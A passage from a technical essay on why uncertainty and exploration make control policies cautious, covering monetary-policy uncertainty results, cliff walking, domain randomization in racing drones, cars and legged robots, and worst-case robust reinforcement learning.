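Shupp's result for carry-over requires more than one period and a penalty on the action. Because of the penalty, the best policy under certainty closes only part of the gap, and uncertainty about carry-over makes it optimal to close more. Without the penalty, the policy would already remove the whole gap on average, so this uncertainty would not strengthen the response. Earlier writers had attributed stronger responses to a correlation between the two uncertain parameters, but Shupp showed that they can arise without one.

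Shupp also described a case in which uncertainty about an action's effect calls for a stricter policy. A government controls wage growth to slow inflation, but the cost function also penalizes wages for falling behind prices. The lenient choice is to let wages keep pace with prices, and the strict one is to hold wage growth near zero. If the effect of wages on later prices is uncertain, high wage growth adds more randomness than low wage growth does. Shupp found that, for some plausible weights in the cost function, the government should therefore be stricter. As in Brainard's argument, the policy moves towards the setting that adds less randomness, which in this problem is the strict one.

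In Shupp's models the parameters change independently from period to period. Domain randomization usually draws them once per episode, and Barlevy gives an example closer to that, in which a policymaker faces shocks that persist from one period to the next by a constant but unknown factor $\rho$. The policymaker sees the last shock and responds with a fixed multiple of it, much as a memoryless policy would. If $\rho$ were known, the best multiple would be $\rho$ itself. If the policymaker knows only that $\rho$ lies in a range with a positive centre, the best multiple is above that centre.

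Suppose, for example, that $\rho$ is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. A policymaker who chooses 0.5 makes the same proportional mistake in both worlds, but disturbances are larger where they persist more. Their variance is about 1.96 times that of each new shock when $\rho$ is 0.7, and 1.10 times when it is 0.3. Mistakes therefore do more damage in the persistent world, which needs the more forceful response, so the best average multiple is 0.56 rather than 0.5. The wider spread of possible worlds has made the policy more forceful.

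*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, computed the best response to a one-off shock in a small simulated economy over 1,000 draws of an uncertain parameter. When only the effect of policy was uncertain, with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the response was weaker than one based on the average parameters. When only persistence was uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 and the same variance, the response was stronger. The stronger response overshot the target if the economy turned out to be less persistent than expected, but that error faded quickly, whereas too weak a response in a more persistent economy would have left a lasting error.

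The simulation assumes that the authority never learns the true parameters. If the first period revealed them, the authority could correct its mistake in the second, and there would be less reason to allow for the uncertainty in advance. A policymaker who discounts later periods more heavily also gains less from preventing lasting errors, so the case for a strong response becomes weaker.

Which effect is larger in a model with many uncertain parameters is an empirical question. In a larger model of the Australian economy, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* reports somewhat stronger responses to most kinds of shock. The change was small compared with the caution central banks show in practice, and the paper concludes that this caution needs an explanation other than Brainard's. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, finds that uncertainty about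 the persistence of inflation can justify a stronger response, while uncertainty about other parameters dampens it. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, credits similar findings to Gregory Chow in 1973 and Roger Craine in 1979.

Worst-case methods can make a controller more aggressive, contrary to a common assumption. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, looked for interest-rate rules that limit the worst outcome in a two-equation model of the United States economy. In most cases, these rules reacted more strongly to inflation and output than the best rule without model uncertainty. Barlevy argues that the stronger reaction comes from the kind of uncertainty in such models, not from the worst-case criterion. In the persistence example, minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst loss both lead to a stronger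 response.

How the response changes with uncertainty depends on the criterion. Suppose each unit of policy has an effect of 1, give or take $e$. As $e$ grows, the response that is best on average weakens steadily, while the response with the best worst case stays at full strength until $e$ reaches 1. Beyond that point it drops to zero, because the policy might push the wrong way. Barlevy treats this jump as a weakness of the worst-case approach, since near the threshold very different responses have almost the same worst case but very different results in other cases.

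### Caution that comes from exploration

A learner's random actions can make it cautious even in a world with no uncertainty. Most reinforcement learning methods take some random actions during training to discover better ones, and near an edge a random action can do as much harm as poor grip.

The standard example is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. A learner crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The grid has no randomness, so the shortest route, right along the cliff edge, is also the best. During training, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value 90 per cent of the time and a random action the other 10 per cent.

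Sutton and Barto compare two methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*. Both estimate a value $Q(S,A)$, the return to expect after taking action $A$ in state $S$, and both move this estimate a little towards a target after every step. The targets differ in one term:

$$\text{Q-learning: } R+\gamma\max_{a}Q(S',a)\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')$$

$R$ is the reward for the step and $S'$ is the next state. Q-learning assumes that the best-rated action will follow. Sarsa uses $A'$, the action the learner actually takes next, which is sometimes random. Q-learning therefore values the route along the edge as if the learner never took random actions, and the learner occasionally falls off during training. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training.

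The longer route scores better on average because it makes falls less likely. One random move in four goes down, so a learner on the edge steps off by accident about 2.5 per cent of the time. Each step along the edge therefore loses at least 2.5 points on average to falls, or 25 points over ten steps. Moving one row up adds only two moves, which lose 2 points, and a fall from there takes more than one bad move. By this rough count, the detour scores worse only when fewer than about 1 move in 100 is random.

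Sutton and Barto note that both methods end up on the shortest route if the rate of random moves falls gradually, which engineers call *annealing*. The penalty of 100 is unchanged, but a learner that no longer slips has no reason to keep away from the edge. Like the crash cost in the hidden-limit example, the penalty affects the route only while there is some chance of incurring it.

A learner can switch from the safer route to the dangerous one well before exploration ends. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives the values Sarsa learns for two actions in a small grid where one route passes through a dangerous state. With 20 per cent random moves, the safer action is valued at 9.27 and the one that leads to the dangerous route at 7.90. With 10 per cent, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so the learner prefers the dangerous route. Q-learning values the same two actions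 at 19.48 and 23.28 whatever the rate of exploration.

Exploration can therefore confound experiments on randomized dynamics. Some widely used methods for training robots add random noise to the actions and, like Sarsa, evaluate the policy with that noise included. Such a method could teach a car to keep away from the edge of the track even in a simulator with exact physics. To credit the margin to domain randomization, an experimenter has to give every policy the same noise schedule, and preferably reduce the noise to almost nothing before training ends. In the hidden-limit example, reducing the noise would not bring the best speed back to 10, because the simulator would still draw different limits.

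### The conditions for caution

The examples suggest five conditions under which a policy with the highest average return is likely to be cautious. These conditions apply to the best policy, which a trained policy may not match.

1. Failure has to cost return. The cost can be an explicit penalty or the reward lost after a crash. In an interactive version of cliff walking, the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Cliff Walking Problem*, setting the cliff penalty to zero shifts the agent to the shortest route. A progress-only racing reward gives similarly little reason to keep a margin if a collision doesn't end the episode.

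2. The result of an action has to be uncertain. An uncertain effect of steering or braking qualifies, but uncertain drift can make the best controller more forceful. Additive noise makes no difference in the linear example, but it can matter near an abrupt failure. If a gust adds a random amount to the speed of a car whose true limit is 10, the problem is the same as having an uncertain limit, and the driver should slow down.

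3. The policy has to choose before it knows the dynamics. A driver who could see the limit before each bend would drive exactly at it and average 10 points at every range. At $w=8$, that is almost twice the 5.06 points available to a driver who cannot see it. A policy that receives the true friction as an input may therefore show no caution after the same randomized training.

4. Some available action has to be less sensitive to the uncertainty. A car can usually slow down, and at lower speed it depends less on grip. A bicycle loses stability when it slows, so driving slower is not an obvious refuge from uncertain dynamics. This may help explain why Jenelten and colleagues' randomized riding policy was no slower than the unrandomized one, though they did not test the explanation. A drone cannot reduce its thrust much below its weight without falling.

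5. The range must not be so wide that gambling pays. In the hidden-limit example with a single bend, the driver starts to accept crashes when $w$ exceeds $(10+c)/3$, where $c$ is the crash cost. The threshold is 3.3 with no cost and 6.7 with a cost of 10, and at $w=8$ only a cost of 14 or more would keep the driver at the fully safe speed. The same range can therefore produce a careful policy under one reward and a reckless one under another.

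## What domain randomization does to racing cars, drones and walking robots

A real machine has many more uncertain parameters than the problems solved by hand (the simulator of a racing drone can have more than 20). In most experiments, widening the randomization range eventually makes the machine slower, but only some experiments also measure whether its margin grows.

### Racing drones

The most direct measurements come from Ferede and colleagues, who raced two drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, round a figure-eight of seven square gates. They estimated each drone's thrust, drag, motor lag and turning response from manual flights. They then trained four policies per drone with the same reward, varying these estimates by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The explicit penalty for a crash is only 10 points, which the unrandomized 5-inch drone earns in about 1.2 seconds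 of flight.

The results for the 5-inch drone include a fifth, "general" policy, which the team trained on a much wider range to fly both drones.

| Randomization | Simulated reward | Crashes per 1,000 simulated flights | Simulated speed (m/s) | Real speed (m/s) | Gates passed per real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4 | 20 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 92.8 | 15 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 46–47 |
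| 20% | 88.3 | 3 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 74.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 41–42 |
| General | 76.8 | 12 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 46 |

The speeds are averages over three 12-second flights from a hover, which the team flew on the real drone and repeated in simulation from the same starting conditions.

In simulation, the four specialised policies meet both parts of the definition of caution. As the range widened from 0 to 30 per cent, the reward fell by a quarter and crashes fell from 20 to 1 in 1,000 flights. That drop is too large to be chance, though the difference between 20 and 15 crashes could easily be. For the 3-inch drone, crashes also fell, from 6 to 3 and then to none, and the reward fell from 78.6 to 60.0.

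The real flights show only the loss of speed, because every policy with at least 10 per cent randomization kept passing gates in all three flights, leaving no failures to compare. The 5-inch drone's average speed at each of these levels varied by no more than about 0.1 metres per second, even though the battery went from full to nearly empty over the three flights. The ranking by speed is therefore unlikely to be due to a single flight, although it seems to rest on one trained policy per level.

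Because the unrandomized policy failed on the real drone, a moderate range improved performance there and only widening it further cost speed.

The size of that loss depends on whether one measures pace by speed or by gates passed. The 20 per cent policy flew more slowly than the 10 per cent policy but passed more gates, because it took a shorter line. In simulation, the distance flown per gate (average speed times 12 seconds, divided by the number of gates) was about 2.3 metres for the unrandomized policy and 2.0 metres for the 30 per cent policy. On the real 5-inch drone, randomization of up to 20 per cent did not reduce the number of gates passed.

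The same figures give a rough estimate of the extra margin. If the smaller loop has the same shape as the larger one, the 30 per cent policy turns with a little under 0.6 times the acceleration of the unrandomized policy, which would leave it spare thrust to make up for a weak motor or a drift off line. Ferede and colleagues did not report spare thrust or distance to the gate edges at each level.

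### A much wider range

The general policy had to fly both drones. Its simulated motor lag, for instance, ranged from 10 to 100 milliseconds, although the measured lag was 40 milliseconds on each drone. Caution did not simply grow with the range. This policy flew the real 5-inch drone faster than the 30 per cent policy did, at 7.8 against 7.0 metres per second, and crashed more often in simulation.

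This resembles the hidden-limit example, in which the best speed rises again, along with crashes, once the range is wide enough. The 3-inch drone fits the pattern too. In simulation the general policy flew it at 8.6 metres per second and crashed 54 times in 1,000 flights, while the 30 per cent policy flew it at 6.9 metres per second and never crashed. The 3-inch drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the 5-inch one and lies near the bottom of the general policy's thrust range. A policy that accepts some risk of crashing would fly at a speed that suits most drones in its range and crash more with the weak ones.

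Incomplete learning could also explain these results. The gambling driver in the example crashes only when the limit is low, but the general policy also crashed 12 times on the 5-inch drone, one of the most powerful in its range. The general policy had the same small network (three layers of 64 neurons) and the same 100 million training steps as the specialised policies, but had to learn a far more varied task.

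The general policy trains on a greater variety of drones than a specialised policy with the 30 per cent range, but those drones are better balanced. For a specialised policy, the simulator scales each propeller's turning effect separately, so a random draw can produce a badly lopsided drone. On the 5-inch drone, one propeller's roll effect is about 711 in the paper's units, and a 30 per cent draw can change it by up to 213 in either direction. For the general policy, the simulator draws one roll value for all four propellers and lets each differ from it by at most 50.

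A policy that must correct a strong pull to one side, without knowing which side in advance, may do better by flying slowly. That could explain why the 30 per cent policy is slow without assuming that the general policy gambles. Lee warns that randomizing implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour, and some of the lopsided drones may be such combinations. Testing the non-monotone prediction would require widening one range well beyond 30 per cent while keeping the same centre and pattern of variation.

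### Drones in competition

Drones have flown fast even with much wider randomization. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe their laboratory's drone, which won a race for autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The team used six policies and varied most parameters by 40 to 50 per cent. The fastest policy completed two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached about 100 kilometres per hour. No human pilot in the tournament finished in under 19 seconds. The time lost to randomization is unknown, though, because there is no unrandomized policy on the same track to compare with.

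Bahnam and colleagues report that more aggressive policies were faster but less reliable. The most reliable policy, whose best time was about 23 seconds, succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights. But the policies differed in more than the width of the randomization. The reward's maximum-speed setting was 10 for the two slowest policies and 99, in effect no limit, for three of the others. The gate size in training was 0.40 metres for the two slowest and 0.55 metres for the fastest. If, as its name suggests, this setting determines the opening the simulated drone must pass through, a smaller value would teach the drone to stay clear of the real frame. Much of the slow policies' caution may therefore come from the designers' choice of these settings.

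The closest comparison is between two policies trained from scratch with the same maximum-speed setting of 99. One had 40 per cent randomization on nearly every parameter, and its best time was between 18 and 19 seconds. The other had 50 per cent on most parameters and was slower, with a best time between 19 and 20 seconds. The policies also differed in gate size, a penalty on the motor commands and network details, any of which could account for the gap.

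The evidence that slower policies were safer is weak. In 100 simulated flights per policy, with every parameter varied by 30 per cent, all six policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, and the fastest succeeded in 94 per cent. In real flight, the policy that won the main time trial completed 5 of 7 flights, a lower rate than 38 of 43, but with only seven flights the gap could be chance. Both crashes happened because hard manoeuvres overloaded the accelerometer, causing errors in the drone's estimate of its position and motion that the training simulator did not model. Flying more slowly might have avoided the overload, even though training had not prepared the drone for it.

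Other racing teams keep their ranges much narrower. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training that varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10 per cent and mass by 5 per cent, and added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds. The team had an accurate model and used randomization to cover differences between individual drones and aerodynamic effects that are hard to model. A team with a less accurate model may need wider ranges and have to accept any loss of speed that results.

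### A racing car with uncertain grip

In experiments with a small electric car, Czechmanowski and colleagues varied how widely they randomized the car's parameters and which ones they randomized. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied the chosen parameters by factors from a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. At the widest setting, about 1 draw in 20 lies more than 20 per cent from the nominal value. One group of policies trained with only friction varied, since dust and temperature can change the grip of a real track. For the other group, the simulator varied every parameter of the car model, including mass, inertia and weight distribution.

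The team tested each setting over 20 laps and recorded lap time and off-track error. Within each group, wider randomization gave slower laps and smaller off-track errors, as expected if the policies were more cautious. The randomized values were drawn from a bell curve, which has no cutoff, so no fast line is safe on every draw, and even the best policy has to accept some risk and weigh it against speed.

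Policies trained with every parameter varying were slower overall than those trained with varying friction, and strayed further off the track. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the slower driving to the more conservative strategy that a memoryless policy needs. Caution explains the longer laps but not the extra straying, since a cautious car should stay further inside the track.

Less precise control of the car would produce both results. If inertia and weight distribution are unknown, the same steering command turns the car by different amounts, and a memoryless policy has to choose steering that is not quite right for any particular car. Alternatively, a policy on the harder task may have had too little time to learn before its learning slowed. Every policy had 120 million training steps and the same network with two layers of 256 neurons, and the learning rate fell tenfold over the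 run.

The paper does not state whether these laps were on the real car or in simulation. If they were on the real car, the lap times reflect both any learned caution and errors in the simulator. Such errors slowed the car by 18 per cent in the team's test without actuator lag. For their main policy, the researchers varied friction with a standard deviation of 0.02, the smallest amount of randomization they tried.

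### Walking robots: less speed without a clear gain in safety

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that in 2018 Tan and colleagues used randomized physics to train a four-legged robot, the Minitaur, from scratch in simulation, then ran the controller on the real machine. The Minitaur had a significant delay in its control loop and needed randomized delay in training.

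Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, asked whether other four-legged robots need randomization at all. Without it, they trained policies for the Laikago robot to trot and to pace, a gait in which the two legs on the same side move together, and the policies worked on the real robot. The trotting robot carried an extra 10 kilograms and tolerated an added delay of 16 milliseconds, although its real delay was under 4 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for the robot's body mass was typically within 5 per cent of the true value. The robot therefore already had more margin than the known errors required.

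Randomization also did not make up for poor design. Xie and colleagues trained some pacing policies without the robot's body velocity as an input, and some trotting policies with much stiffer joint control. Both failed on the real robot, with or without randomization. The pacing robot often fell sideways because it could not control its sideways speed.

For the trotting policies with the original design, randomization lowered the top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the real robot. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can produce slower movement without an explicit penalty. The reward measured only how closely the robot matched a reference motion in joint angles, position and orientation, with no term for effort, force or risk. Exploration noise alone probably wasn't the cause either, because it had the same fixed size for every policy and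 the researchers removed it for testing. But they don't report how much the two speeds varied across training runs, and the slower policy may have been less well trained.

They also do not report how much margin the slower trot gained. They tested randomized policies with the two flawed designs. For each, they found the largest extra load, delay and sideways push at which the simulated robot stayed upright for more than 10 seconds. The results below are averages over three policies.

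| Design | Randomized | Extra load (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace without velocity input | No | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| Pace without velocity input | Yes | 9 | 38 | 13 |
| Trot with stiff joints | No | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Trot with stiff joints | Yes | 8 | 41 | 12 |

The randomized training varied joint stiffness, mass by 20 per cent, inertia by 50 per cent, and delay up to 20 milliseconds. The policies tolerated much longer delays but, on average, smaller loads and weaker pushes, even though varying the mass might be expected to help with loads. For the stiff trot, the differences in load and push are within the large variation between policies, but for the pace they exceed it.

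These policies could handle delays of around 40 milliseconds, far more than the robot needed, since its own delay was under 4. A controller that must tolerate old measurements cannot correct sharply without overshooting, which could explain the weaker resistance to pushes, though Xie and colleagues did not test this. They found a more useful gain from randomizing delay alone, which raised the tolerable delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. They recommend randomizing only parameters whose errors are large enough to cause failure.

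A later study of a humanoid robot also found that more randomization can worsen performance, but its results are hard to interpret as caution. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* tested TOCABI, a robot 180 centimetres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms, after varying friction and link mass by 20, 40 or 60 per cent. The error in forward speed was lowest with the 40 per cent range, which the paper calls the reference range, and highest with the 20 per cent range. Errors in sideways speed and turning changed little.

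The researchers attribute poor nominal performance after very wide randomization to conservative behaviour, but tracking errors alone cannot confirm this. The narrow range may have done worst because its policy relied too heavily on details of the training simulator, since the researchers measured nominal tracking in a different one.

In another test in the study, the policy trained with the reference range averaged only 0.42 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8 under nominal conditions. Instead of varying physical parameters, the study's own method adds random joint torques that depend on the robot's state, and its policy averaged 0.83. The slower policy was also less robust. When the test drew physical parameters from the reference range, 94.1 per cent of 2,048 simulated robots succeeded with the slower policy, against 99.7 per cent with the study's method. On soft, uneven simulated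 ground, robots from all three of the slower policy's training runs fell within 6 seconds.

If this robot walked slowly out of caution, the caution did not protect it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter randomization, because the parameter-randomized policy also trained with sensor noise and random pushes. The reported speeds are also hard to reconcile. A robot that averages 0.42 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8 must have a tracking error of at least 0.38, but the paper gives 0.2013 for the same command in its other nominal test. The reward also penalises energy use, sudden changes of action, and hard landings. Randomization could make these penalties matter more, as it does with a crash penalty, so the slowness may depend partly on them.

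Randomization does not always slow a machine down, either, as Jenelten and colleagues' bicycle showed.

### Caution or unfinished learning

Wide randomization can make training fail, so a slow or clumsy policy may not be the best one available. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated four-legged robots, varying seven groups of conditions: motor behaviour, mass, external disturbances, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass and starting state. When the ranges were wide from the start, the robots fell so early that the episodes contained little useful experience, and training collapsed.

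Their alternative widens the ranges of one group at a time. After each step, the system checks whether the policy can walk under the new conditions and still performs well under the old ones. If so, training continues from there; otherwise, it returns to the last successful policy and tries a smaller step or a different group. The policy later learned to handle some ranges that it had failed on early in training. Performance after wide randomization can therefore depend on the order in which a policy encounters the conditions as well as on how wide their ranges are.

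The type of network also mattered. With gradual widening, a transformer, which processes sequences, mastered about 46 per cent of the permitted range for motor behaviour, 55 per cent for disturbances and 43 per cent for centre of mass. An ordinary feed-forward network trained the same way reached about 30, 14 and 15 per cent. The transformer's advantage does not necessarily come from greater capacity, since it may also be able to infer the dynamics from a sequence of observations.

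Varying more parameters did not always make the policy more robust. Bai and colleagues compared gradually widening the ranges of all seven parameter groups with widening only four (motor behaviour, mass, disturbances and centre of mass). On a severe test that shifted all seven at once, the policy trained with four widened groups succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time and the one trained with seven 28.1 per cent, averaged over five training runs. They suggest that the extra groups used up training time and left fewer episodes from which the robot could learn to recover. The same could have happened to the racing car when every parameter varied. But Bai and colleagues measured success under harsh conditions, not nominal speed, so their results do not show that better training would recover the speed lost to randomization.

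Some of the speed the 5-inch drone lost with 30 per cent randomization looks like caution, since unfinished learning is unlikely to explain all of it. A policy that had learned less would probably be slower and crash more, but this one crashed once in 1,000 simulated flights, compared with 20 times for the unrandomized policy.

Part of the lost speed could still come from too little training. Ferede and colleagues chose their network size because it earned the highest reward of those they tried, after 100 million steps in each of three runs. With the same amount of training, giving the policy the drone's true parameters as inputs brought no clear improvement, although a policy with that information should be able to fly each drone closer to its own limit. Training the 30 per cent policy for several times as long would help separate the effect of too little training from that of the policy's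 safety margin. If it became faster without crashing more often, too little training would explain the speed it gained, and only the remaining loss could be due to the margin.

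## Training against the worst case

Worst-case training scores a policy only on the most damaging dynamics in the allowed set, so a policy can't make up for a rare crash with gains on other draws, as it can under domain randomization. In the hidden-limit example, a driver takes a bend without knowing the top safe speed. At the widest range, $w=8$, the limit lies somewhere between 2 and 18. At any speed above 2, the tyres fail for some possible limit, so the worst-case reward is zero. At 2 or below they always hold, and the reward equals the speed. The worst-case driver therefore chooses 2 and never crashes, while the average-case driver chooses 9 and crashes 43.75 per cent of the time.

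The worst-case driver never crashes but gives up most of the reward. Driving at 2 earns 2 points on every draw, while driving at 9 earns an average of 5.06. The worst-case choice does not depend on the probabilities. If the range extended down to 1, the driver would slow to 1, even if limits that low almost never occurred. If it extended down to zero, every speed would have a worst case of zero, so the objective could not rank them.

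### Worst-case training as risk aversion

The conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, connects the two drivers. At $w=8$, a speed $v$ above 2 fails on a share $(v-2)/16$ of the draws. If $\alpha$ is larger than that, the worst outcomes include all the crashes, which earn nothing, and some safe draws, which earn $v$ each. The objective is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=v\cdot\frac{\alpha-(v-2)/16}{\alpha}$$

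This peaks at $v=8\alpha+1$, so the driver chooses that speed or 2, whichever is higher.

| Share of outcomes that counts ($\alpha$) | Best speed | Chance of a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 9 | 43.75% | 5.06 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 18.75% | 4.06 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 6.25% | 2.81 |
| 0.125 or less | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering $\alpha$ gradually turns the average-case driver into the worst-case one.

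Grand-Clément presents a theorem that makes the connection exact for *coherent* risk measures. These satisfy a few consistency conditions and include the plain average, the conditional value at risk and the worst case. Each equals the lowest expected return over some set of probability distributions. For the conditional value at risk, that set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was originally. At $\alpha=0.5$, an adversary could therefore double the probability of the limits between 2 and 10 and rule out the rest. A driver who goes at 5 would then average 3.125 points, the same as the average over the worst half of the original draws.

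*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) extends this result to tasks with many steps. The adversary may multiply the probabilities of what happens next at every step, but the product of its multipliers over a whole run may not exceed $1/\alpha$. The worst expected cost under this limit equals the conditional value at risk of the total cost.

A designer who adopts such an objective has chosen a degree of risk aversion, even if the reward has no term for risk. The size of the allowed set has the same role as $\alpha$. The resulting caution is hardly a by-product, since the objective puts protection against bad outcomes ahead of average performance. But the designer may not have chosen the form of that protection, which could be a lower speed, a wider margin or a stronger correction.

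### Learning the worst case

The worst limit in the driving example is easy to find, but nobody can work out by hand the most damaging dynamics for a robot with many joints. Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary to search for them, after choosing where it could push. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, it could apply forces to the torso and both feet. On Hopper, which has one leg, it could push only the foot. An adversary can also have powers that the robot lacks, such as changing the friction of the floor.

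At every step, the controller (the *protagonist*) and the adversary observe the same state and act at the same time, and the simulator combines their actions. The two take turns learning, because otherwise the protagonist could learn to cancel one fixed pattern of pushes and remain vulnerable to any other.

Pinto and colleagues start from the conditional value at risk rather than from the absolute worst case. They argue that optimizing average performance over possible dynamics ignores risk, and that many policies trained that way would fail in a different environment. One could train on the worst share of runs directly by simulating many values of mass and friction and keeping only the worst results. Pinto and colleagues instead train an adversary to produce bad runs, and the limit on its force replaces the percentile $\alpha$. The two are only loosely equivalent, because a force limit does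 not specify a percentile, and a trained adversary may miss the most damaging pushes.

### Combinations that cannot occur together

The standard model of worst-case control is the *robust Markov decision process*, an ordinary control problem except that the set $U$ of allowed dynamics replaces the single known rule.

Most methods assume that the set is *rectangular*, which means that it has a separate part for each state $s$ and action $a$:

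$$U=\prod_{s,a}U_{s,a}$$

The adversary can pick any member of each part, whatever it picks in the others. The worst case then breaks down into single steps:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in U_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,V(s')\Big]$$

$V(s)$ is the best worst-case return from state $s$, $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. Without rectangularity, this equation can fail, because the adversary's choice in one state may rule out choices in others. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) explains that, for uncertainty sets with flat faces, rectangular problems can be solved in polynomial time, while non-rectangular ones are NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for them.

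A rectangular model can make a controller too cautious because it includes combinations of conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose a car drives along a straight open road and back, in a steady wind that blows along the road in an unknown direction. The car earns $10+z$ points on the way out and $10-z$ on the way back, where $z$ lies between −2 and 2. It can also take a sheltered road and earn 9 points each way. The open road always earns 20 points in total, while the sheltered road earns 18. But a rectangular model lets $z$ differ between the two legs, so it allows a headwind both ways, which lowers the worst case on the open road to 16. The worst-case policy therefore takes the sheltered road and gives up 2 points to avoid a combination of winds that cannot occur.

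Rectangularity adds no conservatism if the same parameter value is the worst everywhere. In the hidden-limit example, a limit of 2 is the worst possible value on every bend, so a driver with one fixed speed has the same worst case whether or not the adversary can change the limit between bends. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports a related result for *r-rectangular* sets, in which a few shared factors determine the dynamics at every state. Researchers introduced these sets to reduce conservatism, but the paper shows that the optimal policy can be found by solving a problem over a larger set, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Linking the dynamics of different states therefore does not always make the answer less conservative.

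Conservatism can also build up over time. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* describes rectangular sets as very conservative because the worst can happen at every step. Suppose a car passes ten bends and has an even chance of a bonus point at each. It collects 5 points on average, and about 3.8 on average in the worst half of its runs. An adversary that can double the probability of a bad result at every bend can make the car miss every bonus, which would happen by chance only once in 1,024 runs. If the adversary can instead at most double the probability of any complete sequence of results, it can lower the average only to about 3.8.

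Another remedy limits how fast the dynamics can change. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) represents the dynamics as a vector of parameters that can change only by a limited amount at each step, and proposes three algorithms that differ in how much information the controller receives. In the wind example, if the wind can change by at most 1 between the two legs, the worst total on the open road is 19 points, and the policy chooses that road again. It would switch to the sheltered road only if the wind could change by more than 2.

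Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) also link disturbances across time in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They treat training as a game in which the players have incomplete information, and report greater robustness than earlier methods against both linked and independent disturbances. Greater robustness under attack does not show that the policies recovered nominal speed, so how much caution the method removes is uncertain.

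### Firmer control instead of slower motion

Protection against the worst case does not have to mean gentle behaviour. In the linear example, a controller applies a correction $u=-Kx$ when the car is a distance $x$ from its line. Let an adversary add a push $d$, so that the next distance is $x+u+d$. To limit its strength, charge it $\lambda d^2$ for each push, which makes the cost of a step $x^2+u^2-\lambda d^2$. The controller minimizes the total and the adversary maximizes it. The same method as before, with the total cost written as $Px^2$, gives an equation for the gain $K$:

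$$\frac{1}{K}-1=\frac{1}{1+K}-\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

When the penalty $\lambda$ on the adversary's pushes is infinite, the gain is 0.62, the same as without uncertainty. With $\lambda=5$ it rises to 0.72. The most damaging push always points away from the line, and at this $\lambda$ it equals about half the error that remains after the correction. From an error of 10, the firmer controller leaves 2.8 and the adversary adds about 1.5. With a gain of 0.62, the controller would have left 3.8 and the same adversary would have added about 2.0.

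Random pushes leave the controller's gain unchanged because they do not depend on the error. Adversarial pushes do depend on it, so they act like a drift that carries more of the error over to the next step. A controller trained against them responds more firmly. Its return is about 2 per cent worse when there are no pushes, but it gains margin by taking larger actions.

Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary with a similar effect against a controller for an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart. When the cart is moving quickly and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The pole then falls unless the cart speeds up further, so slowing down does not prevent the fall.

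Adversarial training did not consistently lower performance without disturbances in their experiments either. The best adversarially trained policy for HalfCheetah scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best ordinary one. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. The adversarial scores for Swimmer and Hopper were about 1 per cent lower, and both policies reached the maximum on the pendulum task. The team trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, and the average scores for the four moving robots were also higher with adversarial training. The usual HalfCheetah reward consists mainly of forward speed, so its higher score probably means faster running.

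No policy can beat the best one for the nominal dynamics when tested on those dynamics. If adversarial training produces a higher nominal score than ordinary training, ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum. The gain therefore comes from better learning, and it can hide a loss caused by the worst-case objective, since a policy could be too cautious for the nominal robot and still beat a poorly trained baseline.

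### Where the gains without disturbance come from

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, tried to separate these effects. Their adversary interferes with the robot's own actions. In the *probabilistic* version, it takes over completely with a small probability at each step, like somebody who suddenly shoves the robot. In the *noisy* version, every action is a mixture:

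$$a_{\text{applied}}=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\bar a$$

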